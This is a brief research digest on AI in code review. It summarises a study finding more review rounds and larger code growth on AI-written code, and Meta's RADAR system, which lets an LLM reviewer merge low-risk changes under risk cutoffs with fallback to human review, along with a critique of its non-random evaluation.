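*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Code size and complexity also increased more after developers adopted suggestions from agents than after they adopted suggestions from human reviewers.

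*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge low-risk changes without a human reviewer. A statistical model first ranks changes by their risk of causing an incident, and Meta sets different cutoffs for human and automated authors. A person's change normally qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For automated sources the cutoff is the safest 20%, or 50% for approved tasks with a good safety record. An AI agent's task must also have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days.

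An LLM reviewer then reads the change and can approve it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. If there is any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. Many false rejections are tolerable because a rejected change only has to wait for an ordinary review.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers later reversed its changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and its changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so both rates would probably be low even if the LLM reviewer contributed nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Measuring the reviewer's contribution would require sending some equally low-risk changes through the other checks without it.
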